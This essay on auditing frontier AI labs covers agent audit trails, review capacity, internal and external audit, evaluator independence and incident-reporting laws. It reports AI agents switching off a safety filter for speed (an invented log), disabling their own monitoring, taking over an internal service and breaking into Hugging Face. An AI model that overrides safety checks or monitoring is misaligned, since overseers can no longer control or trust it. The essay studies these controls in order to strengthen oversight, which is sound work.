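### An entry with one field missing

The entry below is invented, but an automated system could easily produce one like it.

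| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2026, 02:14:09 UTC |
| Account | train-pipeline |
| Change | Hazardous-chemistry filter switched from on to off |
| Training run | R-0417 |
| Reason | Filter timing out; restore normal speed |
| Automated tests | Passed |
| Requested by | (blank) |

In August a tester notices that the finished model answers questions about toxic gases unusually well. Investigators find this entry within an hour, so they know what changed, when, and which model it affected. But 30 engineers and all their agents share the train-pipeline account, so the account name doesn't identify which person or agent made the change.

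An engineer may have told an agent to switch the filter off for one night and then forgotten about it, in which case the lab should make every exception expire automatically. Or she may have asked only for a faster pipeline and the agent chose to switch the filter off, in which case the lab should stop agents from changing safety filters at all. Without her name, the investigators can't ask her which happened.

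They also can't look up what else the same person or agent changed that week. To find out whether other filters are off, they have to check every change anyone made through the account.

### When agents write most of the code

By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. Claude wrote a few per cent of the code added to the company's codebase in early 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Its share exceeded 90% in September, according to the company's amended prospectus, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

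Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed that this had happened even at his own company. Judging by the 2026 figures, his prediction was about a year early.

The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. In January, Nolan (2026) reported statements from engineers in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, but these describe the engineers' own code, not a whole codebase.

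Agents are also taking over some decisions about research. Campbell (2026) reported in September that Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D work. An audit trail that covers only code would therefore miss some of what agents decide, such as which experiment to run next.

The labs publish much less about how much of this work people check. Anthropic says that an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase, and that human review could become the bottleneck. AI News reports that a model at OpenAI read tens of millions of internal coding-agent sessions over about five months and passed roughly 1,000 to people. People therefore saw fewer than one in ten thousand sessions through that system, and many of the ones they saw came from deliberate tests. Engineers may have read far more during their ordinary work.

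### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that whoever does something should not also approve it. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, brought down the British bank Barings in 1995 after hiding huge losses for years. He could hide them because he also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades.

Software companies apply the same rule by having one programmer review another's code. When an engineer asks an agent for a change and then approves it herself, the record shows an author and a reviewer, but only one person was involved. A lab can fix this by treating whoever instructed the agent as the author and requiring approval from someone else.

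It is less clear whether review by a second AI agent counts as review by someone else. Anthropic calculated that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had already got past skilled engineers, so this is good evidence that automation strengthens control. The reviewer would probably catch a larger share of ordinary bugs.

But it would still have missed two thirds of the bugs in that sample. Adding an equally good reviewer that made independent mistakes would reduce the share missed to about 44% (⅔ × ⅔), while adding a copy of the same model that missed exactly the same bugs would leave it at 67%. The result for two copies of a model is probably somewhere in between, so adding more copies is a poor substitute for a person or a different kind of check.

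Even when duties are separated, shared credentials can keep the record from showing it. An agent often works through an employee's account, so the record shows her name beside actions she never saw. Git, the program most developers use to track changes, accepts whatever author name the user supplies unless the company requires a cryptographic signature. Agents also delegate work to other agents. A lab would need to give each session its own temporary identity and record the whole chain of instructions back to a person.

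A program can save every command an AI agent runs. A laboratory that kept these records could know more about its agents than it ever knew about its staff, since nobody records what two engineers agree in a corridor.

### How much can people read?

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reports from the company's study of its own workforce that someone in engineering or research, reading at 250 words a minute, would need 424 hours to read everything their agents produce in a week. That is more than ten people's full-time work. Most of this text is intermediate work that nobody needs to read, so a fairer test counts only the code the company keeps.

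The following illustrative calculation assumes that each engineer added 100 lines of code a day in 2024 and can now spend two hours a day reviewing code, at 400 lines an hour. That speed is the middle of the 300 to 500 lines an hour that Jason Cohen recommended as a maximum after studying code reviews at Cisco in 2006. The growth multiples come from Anthropic, which reported that a typical engineer added 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to 金融界, the figure for the third quarter was more than 45 times.

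| | 2024 | 8 times as much code | 45 times as much code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines to review per engineer per day | 100 | 800 | 4,500 |
| Reading time | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 11¼ hours |
| Share she can read in two hours | 100% | 100% | 18% |

On these assumptions, human reviewers could only just keep up in the spring of 2026 and had fallen far behind by the autumn. The two multiples may be based on different kinds of average, which would exaggerate the jump between them. Anthropic also warns that counting lines of code overstates productivity, but reviewers still have to read the lines that add little.

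Reviewers also work under time pressure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, reports that agents spend 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic waiting for a person. An engineer who reads carefully therefore delays work that could continue as soon as she clicked "approve". She also cannot easily tell which requests matter. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger.

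Reviewers can still keep up if they read only the changes that could do serious harm. Suppose a tenth of the code affects safety filters, monitoring, access rights or training settings. In the last column, that comes to 450 lines per engineer per day, which would take a little over an hour to read. Automated reviewers and tests can check the rest. But this works only if something other than the agent decides which changes are sensitive. A lab could require human approval for any change to certain files, even if the agent describes the change as harmless.

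### Who may alter the records

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had weakened its safety monitoring after taking routine instructions as permission to do so. A lab should therefore not let an instruction to do a task also give the agent permission to change the monitoring or records of that task. It cannot rely on the agent to recognize this limit, so the system that stores the records has to block the change.

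The same restriction should apply to the engineer who gave the instruction, since she may later be investigated. A team with no part in the work would run the record store, and its software would accept new entries but reject edits and deletions. Changes to the store itself would need approval from two people, at least one of them outside that team.

Hashes can expose tampering by the team that runs the log store. The logging program calculates each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so if someone alters an old entry, the later hashes no longer match. An insider with full control could recalculate the entire chain, but if the lab sends the latest hash to an outsider every day, the outsider's copies would expose the change. The outsider learns nothing about the lab's work from the hash. These checks can show that nobody has changed an entry since the program wrote it, but not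 that the entry was true.

### Apollo's proposals for internal deployment

Many of the missing records concern internal deployment, a company's own use of its models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, argued that the most advanced systems would first be used inside the labs, where governance appeared to be absent. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety staff OpenAI dismissed in 2026, co-wrote the report.

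They drew on industries that handle dangerous microbes, new chemicals and pesticides, and made five proposals:

- Before employees use a model, the lab should test whether it covertly pursues goals of its own.
- Written policies should set out who may use the model and under what conditions, with levels of access that depend on need.
- An Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board should supervise decisions and enforce the rules, through technical monitoring and human review.
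- The lab should share its test results and safety measures with cleared employees and relevant government agencies before internal use begins.
- The lab and governments should plan together for emergencies that the other measures fail to prevent.

The proposals would produce records of access, approvals and evaluations months earlier than a process that begins shortly before release. OpenAI has since adopted something close to the first proposal in its alignment test for Astra. If managers could overrule the new team and board, as they can OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the lab would document its decisions better without necessarily making better ones.

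### Cost, secrecy and surveillance

Storing the text that agents produce costs very little. Hochstein's figures imply that one engineer's agents produce about 8.5 million tokens (fragments of words) a week, or about 34 megabytes of text. The agents of a thousand such engineers would produce a little under 2 terabytes a year, which would cost a few hundred dollars a year to store with a cloud company. Copies of training data and unfinished models take up far more space.

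The larger costs are staff time and the computing that automated reviewers use. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of Anthropic employees' interactive Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. A lab that required a written reason and a second approval for every change would lose much of the speed it gained from agents, so it makes more sense to require them only for sensitive changes.

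A more serious objection is that anyone who stole a complete audit trail would learn how the lab trains its models and where its defences are weak. The trail might also contain passwords that an agent had printed by mistake. Stix and colleagues would limit sensitive information to cleared staff and selected agencies. A lab can also split the trail across separate stores, so that someone who checks approvals never sees the training methods. Splitting the trail makes theft harder, but investigators would need permission from several people to reconstruct everything that happened.

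Employees also have reason to worry about audit trails. Anthropic's workforce study describes private work, in unlogged meetings and direct messages, as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Agents need written context to be useful, but an employee deciding whether to object to a launch needs somewhere to talk to a colleague without leaving a searchable transcript, especially after the dismissals at OpenAI. An audit trail needs to record the changes people make, the approvals they give and the models they use, but not their conversations. A lab should also record every search of the trail for an employee's name, because managers could otherwise use it to look for critics.

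### Records that nobody reads

The strongest objection to audit trails is that a lab may collect them and never read them. Random sampling partly solves this, because it can find common violations without anyone reading every record. If 1% of approvals break the rules, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), whether the lab made ten thousand approvals that year or ten million. Internal auditors could read 300 entries in a few weeks. But if only one approval in a million is dangerous, a sample of the same size has just a 0.03% chance of containing one.

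AI systems can read all the records, and sometimes they do it very well. Anthropic says that after an upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude worked through the running jobs and traced the fault to one obscure setting in about two hours, which would normally take a person two or three days. The company also had a copy of Claude Mythos 5 review its risk report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The Next Web compared this to marking one's own homework.

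That criticism is fair if only the model reviews the records, but a model can also point a human reader to the entries behind its conclusion. She can then check a few dozen entries herself instead of trusting a summary of millions. She still won't know what the model missed, so the lab should give it some records with known faults and count how many of those faults it finds.

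## Internal audit and outside checks

If a lab uses an AI model to read its records, someone still has to check that the model finds the faults it should. In most large companies, internal auditors do this kind of checking. A safety team tests models for dangers and builds safeguards against those it finds, while an internal auditor, who reports to the board, checks whether the tests and safeguards work as the company believes.

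In Schuett's account, the chief risk officer can tell a board how large a risk is, and the chief audit executive, who heads internal audit, can tell it how far to trust that estimate. Directors need both because most work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them only what they want to hear.

### One audit from scope to follow-up

Suppose a lab forbids releasing any model until staff have completed its safety evaluation. The board approves an audit of every release in the past year.

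The auditors first examine the rule's design by asking whether it would work if everyone obeyed it. They find that nobody has defined "completed", so a team could count an evaluation as completed even if half the tests crashed. The release software also never checks for an evaluation, so managers rely on engineers to remember it.

Next, the auditors test whether staff follow the rule. They take their list of releases from the release software, because the safety team's list would omit any release the team never heard about. The software lists 46 releases, while the safety team has records of 40 evaluations. Of the six releases without an evaluation record, four changed only the website around the model, which the rule does not cover, and two were new model versions that a product team had labelled "minor".

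For the 40 releases with records, the auditors compare dates and file hashes. They find that four evaluations ended after the release and three tested an earlier version of the model than customers received. Including the two releases without records, staff broke the rule in 9 of the 42 releases it covered.

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
| Finding | 9 of 42 releases lacked a completed evaluation of the version released |
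| Cause | No definition of "completed", and no check in the release software |
| Impact | A dangerous model could reach the public untested |
| Recommendation | Define the term, and block any release without a matching evaluation |
| Management response | Agreed, with an emergency override that needs a named approver |
| Owner and deadline | Head of deployment, 90 days |

After 90 days, the head of deployment reports that the fix is in place. The auditors check this themselves by trying to release a dummy model that has no evaluation, and the software blocks it. Then they examine the 12 real releases since the fix and find that staff used the override twice, once without naming an approver. They tell the board that the finding stays open.

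Even if a safety team later found nothing wrong with any of the nine models, the auditors would still report the failure, because the same gap would let a dangerous model through. An auditor who compared live models with approvals would also have had a good chance of catching Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India.

### Schuett's argument and the limits he concedes

As far as Schuett could tell from public information in 2024, no frontier lab had an internal audit function. He argued that the labs needed one because their risk management could fail without anyone noticing. The people who build a model often evaluate it too, and they have reasons to play down a worrying result. They may also leave a dangerous ability out of their tests, or misjudge how well a laboratory test predicts behaviour in the real world. An auditor could question how the team chose its tests, sit in on discussions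 of the results and hire outside attackers to probe the lab's security.

Schuett was particularly concerned about promises to pause. A pause costs so much that everyone involved has a strong incentive to conclude that the existing safeguards are adequate. Staff might then follow the wording of a safety framework while ignoring its purpose. An auditor could detect this by attending meetings, interviewing people and reading documents.

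Schuett also thought internal audit would give directors a source of information that managers do not control. He gave the example of OpenAI's board, whose members reportedly felt in 2023 that Altman had withheld important information from them. He did not claim that an auditor would have changed the outcome.

Schuett's last argument concerned whistleblowers. An internal auditor is independent of management but belongs to the company, so an employee could show the auditor confidential evidence without taking it outside. The auditor could then take the matter to the board. This would help an engineer at a Californian lab who cannot count on legal protection if she tells METR. Schuett acknowledged that internal auditors do not typically receive such reports.

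Studies in other industries have linked internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. This doesn't prove that the auditors caused the improvement, because well-run companies may also be more likely to set up good audit departments.

Schuett conceded that internal audit has costs and weaknesses:

- It adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thought auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. Repeating the work might have taken further weeks or months.
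- Managers can capture it. Auditors are independent on paper, but executives often find informal ways to influence them.
- It depends on able people. Few candidates understand both auditing and AI, so labs would have to teach auditors about AI, train AI governance specialists in auditing, or do some of each.

In response to concerns about friction, he said that haste is expensive too. Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But investors could see those mistakes, and they may be less forgiving of a delay if they never hear about the harm it prevented.

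Capture is probably the hardest of these problems to fix. A lab can hire and train people and plan for delay, but an auditor who reports that a launch broke the rules needs directors who will support her against a successful chief executive. To address this, Schuett proposes having outsiders check the company as well.

### Choices in setting up an audit function

Schuett left open how a lab should organise internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question by comparing the options for four decisions.

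| Decision | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models, the systems around them, or governance | Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest |
| Staffing | In-house, co-sourced or outsourced | Outsiders look more independent but need access to secrets |
| Frequency | Yearly, every three or six months, after unexpected events, or continuous | Frequent audits stay current but take up more of the safety and engineering teams' time |
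| Information | Governance papers, procedures, evidence of daily practice, or technical data | Technical data supports the strongest conclusions and would do the most damage in a thief's hands |

An audit that covers only models might show that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, but not that the company can stop someone from stealing the weights. An audit of governance alone can find the right policies in place and still miss security flaws. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but its staff had left a known security flaw unrepaired, and attackers used it. The paper therefore favours combining all three kinds of audit, at different times of the year if necessary.

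Gomez and colleagues recommend that a lab employ its own chief audit executive, who can bring in outside specialists. The most sensitive material can then stay with employees while the specialists question the methods. This arrangement, called co-sourcing, seems to suit a lab, although each side may assume that the other has checked something. A company can also outsource its internal audit at first and bring the work in-house later. The British bank Monzo outsourced all of it in 2018 and did most of it in-house by 2024.

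Yearly audits are standard for high-risk activities, but the paper puts the interval between major model releases at about 110 days, so about three releases would happen between audits. The paper suggests yearly audits for governance and stable systems, and more frequent ones for the areas of highest risk, especially after an incident. After an unexpected event, auditors could do a limited review in six to eight weeks. Software could check logs and access rights continuously, though someone would have to audit the software.

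Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to whatever they need, which in a lab could include model weights and training details. Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping such material in a secure room, limiting how long auditors can see it and recording what they do there. If a lab still withholds the technical evidence, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they could not test. Otherwise, directors may assume that a clean report on the lab's paperwork also clears its models.

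### What the safety frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them under risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. They scored each criterion on a scale from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

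Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, just ahead of OpenAI on 33%. The median was 18%. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied the best commitment on each governance criterion would have scored 75%. Most of the missing governance commitments have therefore already been made by at least one competitor.

| Company | Governance overall | Internal audit | External audit |
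|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 25% | 75% |
| G42 | 38% | 25% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 10% | 10% |

Seven of the 12 companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest because its framework falls under its ordinary corporate governance, which includes independent internal audit. However, Microsoft does not explain whether the auditors examine AI risks or only paperwork. Anthropic scored 75% for external audit because it promised that outsiders would review its compliance roughly once a year. The promised review covered whether staff followed procedures but did not cover whether the procedures worked.

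SaferAI, which produced the scores, had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that scored well. The researchers disclose this and publish the quotations and reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scoring was generous.

These scores measure written promises, so a careful company will score badly if its document is vague, and a careless one can score well by promising a lot. The researchers cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the safety documentation that its framework had led people to expect. Google DeepMind's 10% for internal audit means that its framework gives internal auditors no clear role in AI safety, not that Google has none. The researchers later added a note that Anthropic had replaced its policy in February 2026, but they kept the score for version 2.2.

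### The comparison with financial reporting

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The act requires the managers of a listed American company to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year. At larger companies, an independent auditor must also examine that control and give its own opinion. Managers must disclose any "material weakness", a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility of a serious error in the accounts. The chief executive and finance chief must personally certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

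Anthropic is about to come under these rules. It registers in its S-1 as a "non-accelerated filer", a category normally exempt from the auditor's attestation, but a company of its size will probably lose that status after about a year as a public company. Anthropic does not claim to be an "emerging growth company", which could have delayed attestation for up to five years. Newly listed companies have traditionally had until their second annual report to comply, so an outside opinion on Anthropic's financial controls could come as early as 2028.

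Anthropic has applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq doesn't. The prospectus describes Anthropic as a "controlled company" because its founders hold a majority of the votes. Nasdaq excuses such companies from having a majority of independent directors, though they still need an independent audit committee.

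An independent auditor may soon tell investors whether Anthropic can count its revenue reliably, but nobody is required to tell them whether it can reliably stop a training run. One reason is that accounting has rules for what a correct figure is, and auditors have long experience of judging whether an error is large enough to matter, while safety has no comparable standard. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had stated what probability of a given level of harm it would consider unacceptable, so an auditor would have no agreed limit to test against.

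The law is also less demanding. California requires large labs to follow their own published frameworks. The EU's code of practice calls for companies to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management works but, as Gomez and colleagues note, lets them decide who does it and how.

The lack of an agreed standard is only a partial excuse for not auditing AI labs. An auditor can't yet certify that a model is safe, but she can certify that every release in the past year had a completed evaluation. That requires good records and a clear rule, but not agreement on how much risk is acceptable.

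### Levels of assurance from outsiders

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts examine whole companies, including their internal use of models, their security and the way they make decisions. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, now works at the auditing institute AVERI. To show how much confidence an audit deserves, the paper defines four AI Assurance Levels:

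- AAL-1 represents the best current practice. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives them more confidential information and a view of the company as a whole, so they depend less on its statements.
- AAL-3 would require them to take still less on trust. The technical and organisational means for it do not exist yet.
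- AAL-4, also out of reach at present, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs. Even an AAL-2 audit could miss a determined attempt to deceive the auditors. Stating the audit's level makes this limit clearer than simply calling a lab "audited".

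Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An audit of a model's safeguards may mislead within days if the company changes the model. They propose combining occasional deep reviews of subjects that change slowly, such as governance, with automatic monitoring of settings that change often. Several of the co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would benefit if labs had to commission more of it.

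### Evaluators inside the labs

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack in July, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on company practices that outsiders cannot learn about by testing the finished model, such as whether monitors cover every use and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo had an interest in this argument because it was working to become an embedded evaluator, but the attack supports it.

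METR had already tried a deeper review for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. The pilot covered four weeks and considered the risk that AI agents inside the labs might pursue goals of their own.

Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the July attack under a narrower remit, which excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own inquiry. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but depends on OpenAI for most information about what its staff knew and when.

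In September 2026, Amodei and Altman both promised to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Anthropic announced the following month, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun work with this access. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic also encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

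OpenAI signed agreements with its four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the subjects they will study, but judged that the terms give them less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI said the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The accord commits companies to less than Altman promised, and Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's claim was plausible.

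### Who chooses, who pays and who may publish

At a listed company, an audit committee of independent directors hires the financial auditor, so that managers do not choose who audits them. Labs, by contrast, choose their own safety evaluators. Anthropic's stated criteria for evaluators are sensible: expertise, no equity in the company and no financial dependence on it.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if held to the independence standard for accountants, and that it has too few people for the job.

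The criticism of METR's independence is fair, but few people understand frontier models well enough to evaluate them, and many of those people know one another. As a partial remedy, Brundage and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period before anyone moves between a lab and its auditor. They also propose an official body to inspect the auditors, like the one the United States has for accounting firms.

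Payment can bias an auditor more directly than friendship can. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. METR has in the past declined payment from labs for its evaluations. Accenture, which Anthropic has also named as an evaluator, set up a business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help clients adopt Claude. Accenture therefore has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation, though it may still evaluate Claude honestly.

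An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that how auditors are chosen, paid and checked affects how accurately they report. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their readings. False reports that a factory met the pollution limits fell by 80%, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. AI labs could reproduce most of this design if they all paid into a fund for evaluators and an independent body assigned the evaluators.

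Labs also influence what evaluators can publish. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, none of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. Anthropic has since gone further. It cannot veto METR's reports and may remove information only in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

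The first big test of these terms came within weeks, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In the spring pilot, by contrast, METR had reported that the labs removed nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted.

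Anthropic's reason is believable, since rivals would want details of how a lab speeds up its research. But when the subject of an assessment is itself a trade secret, a category that sounds narrow can cover most of the evidence. The arrangement is tolerable because METR has the right to disclose the removals. Readers know they are relying on METR's judgement and can discount the conclusions if they do not trust it.

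Publication can also lead to corrections. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, then issued an updated review to account for changes it expected the company to make. It promised to publish another update if the final wording affected its opinion. This resembles an internal auditor's follow-up, except that METR has no board to which it can report an unresolved finding.

Evaluators also need a way to make a lab respond. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't influence development decisions. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Anthropic could partly answer that objection, without waiting for a law, by giving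 its Long-Term Benefit Trust the sole right to end METR's access, so that the managers whom METR criticises could not do so. The Trust already approves the choice of outside reviewers for Anthropic's Risk Reports.

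## Reporting incidents inside and outside the company

METR's researchers see only part of what happens at Anthropic, even with company laptops and desks. When something goes wrong at a lab, outsiders usually learn of it because the lab reports it, a victim notices or a journalist finds out. An incident is an event in which an AI system or a control failed and harm followed or could have. An incident that caused no harm, but would have under slightly different conditions, is a near miss.

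A lab can report one incident to several audiences for different reasons. Staff write internal reports so that colleagues can learn from a failure, and the most useful ones are frank about mistakes. Regulators use reports to hold the company accountable, so the law sets a deadline for them and penalises failure to report. Public disclosure lets victims, customers and other labs protect themselves.

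Learning and accountability are conflicting purposes for incident reporting. An engineer will write a more guarded account if she expects it to become evidence in a lawsuit. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They found that few systems serve both purposes, because the two tend to need opposite designs. A government that wants both may have to build separate systems.

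### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. They reported it to their company, which warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to pass the warning on to other airlines.

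The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which understands aircraft but has no power over pilots. Under the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may contact the person for details, and they remove the person's name before publishing anything.

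The FAA does not use reports sent to NASA to punish the people who send them, except in cases of accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, a pilot who reported it to NASA within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was not deliberate. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to report their mistakes. NASA has received more than two million reports.

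Protecting people who report incidents matters most for near misses, because these are easy to keep quiet about. In aviation, often only the crew knows that one happened. Near misses are also far more common than disasters. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. A lab that investigates only harmful events will have few to learn from. OpenAI had a near miss in early July 2026, when agents took over a shared internal service and staff shut it down. Six days later, agents broke into Hugging Face.

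NASA's system is hard to copy. America's railway regulator also asked NASA to run a confidential reporting scheme, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI companies would be hard to recruit too, since they compete fiercely and guard their technical data. AI companies also have almost no trade unions, and unions help to run another of the FAA's reporting programmes.

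A lab could still adopt the main idea internally by promising in writing not to punish honest mistakes that staff report promptly, and by sending the reports to a team with no say over anyone's pay or promotion. OpenAI employees might not trust such a promise after the dismissals of October 2026, so an outside body that hears their warnings could also take these reports.

### What the law requires in December 2026

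California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require developers to report a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that the two laws define the term identically, as does a law in Illinois. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or injury follows.
- A catastrophic risk comes true, such as an accident with more than 50 deaths.
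- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury follows.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that don't sign, such as Meta, have to show compliance in another way.

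| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 for signatories, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| What to report | The four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four kinds | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, a death, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
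| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| Later reports | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

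California's 15-day deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident, according to the text of the law that Counsel Stack reproduces. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the same 24-hour rule in New York. The European deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved.

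New York's law changed twice before taking effect. Under the version the governor signed in December 2025, the 72-hour reporting period could also start when a company reasonably believed that an incident had occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. These amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their earlier level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so victims cannot sue under it.

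These American fines are small for companies of this size. OpenAI's annualised revenue is about $40 billion, or $1 million every 13 minutes. A European fine of 3% of that revenue would be $1.2 billion.

The reports also differ in content. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The EU Code also requires the chain of events, an analysis of the root cause and the corrective measures, and companies must keep their documentation for at least five years, according to Kodama and Chen.

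None of the three regimes requires a company to tell the public about incidents. Californian reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will instead publish an anonymised summary each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### Duties on internal use

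SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

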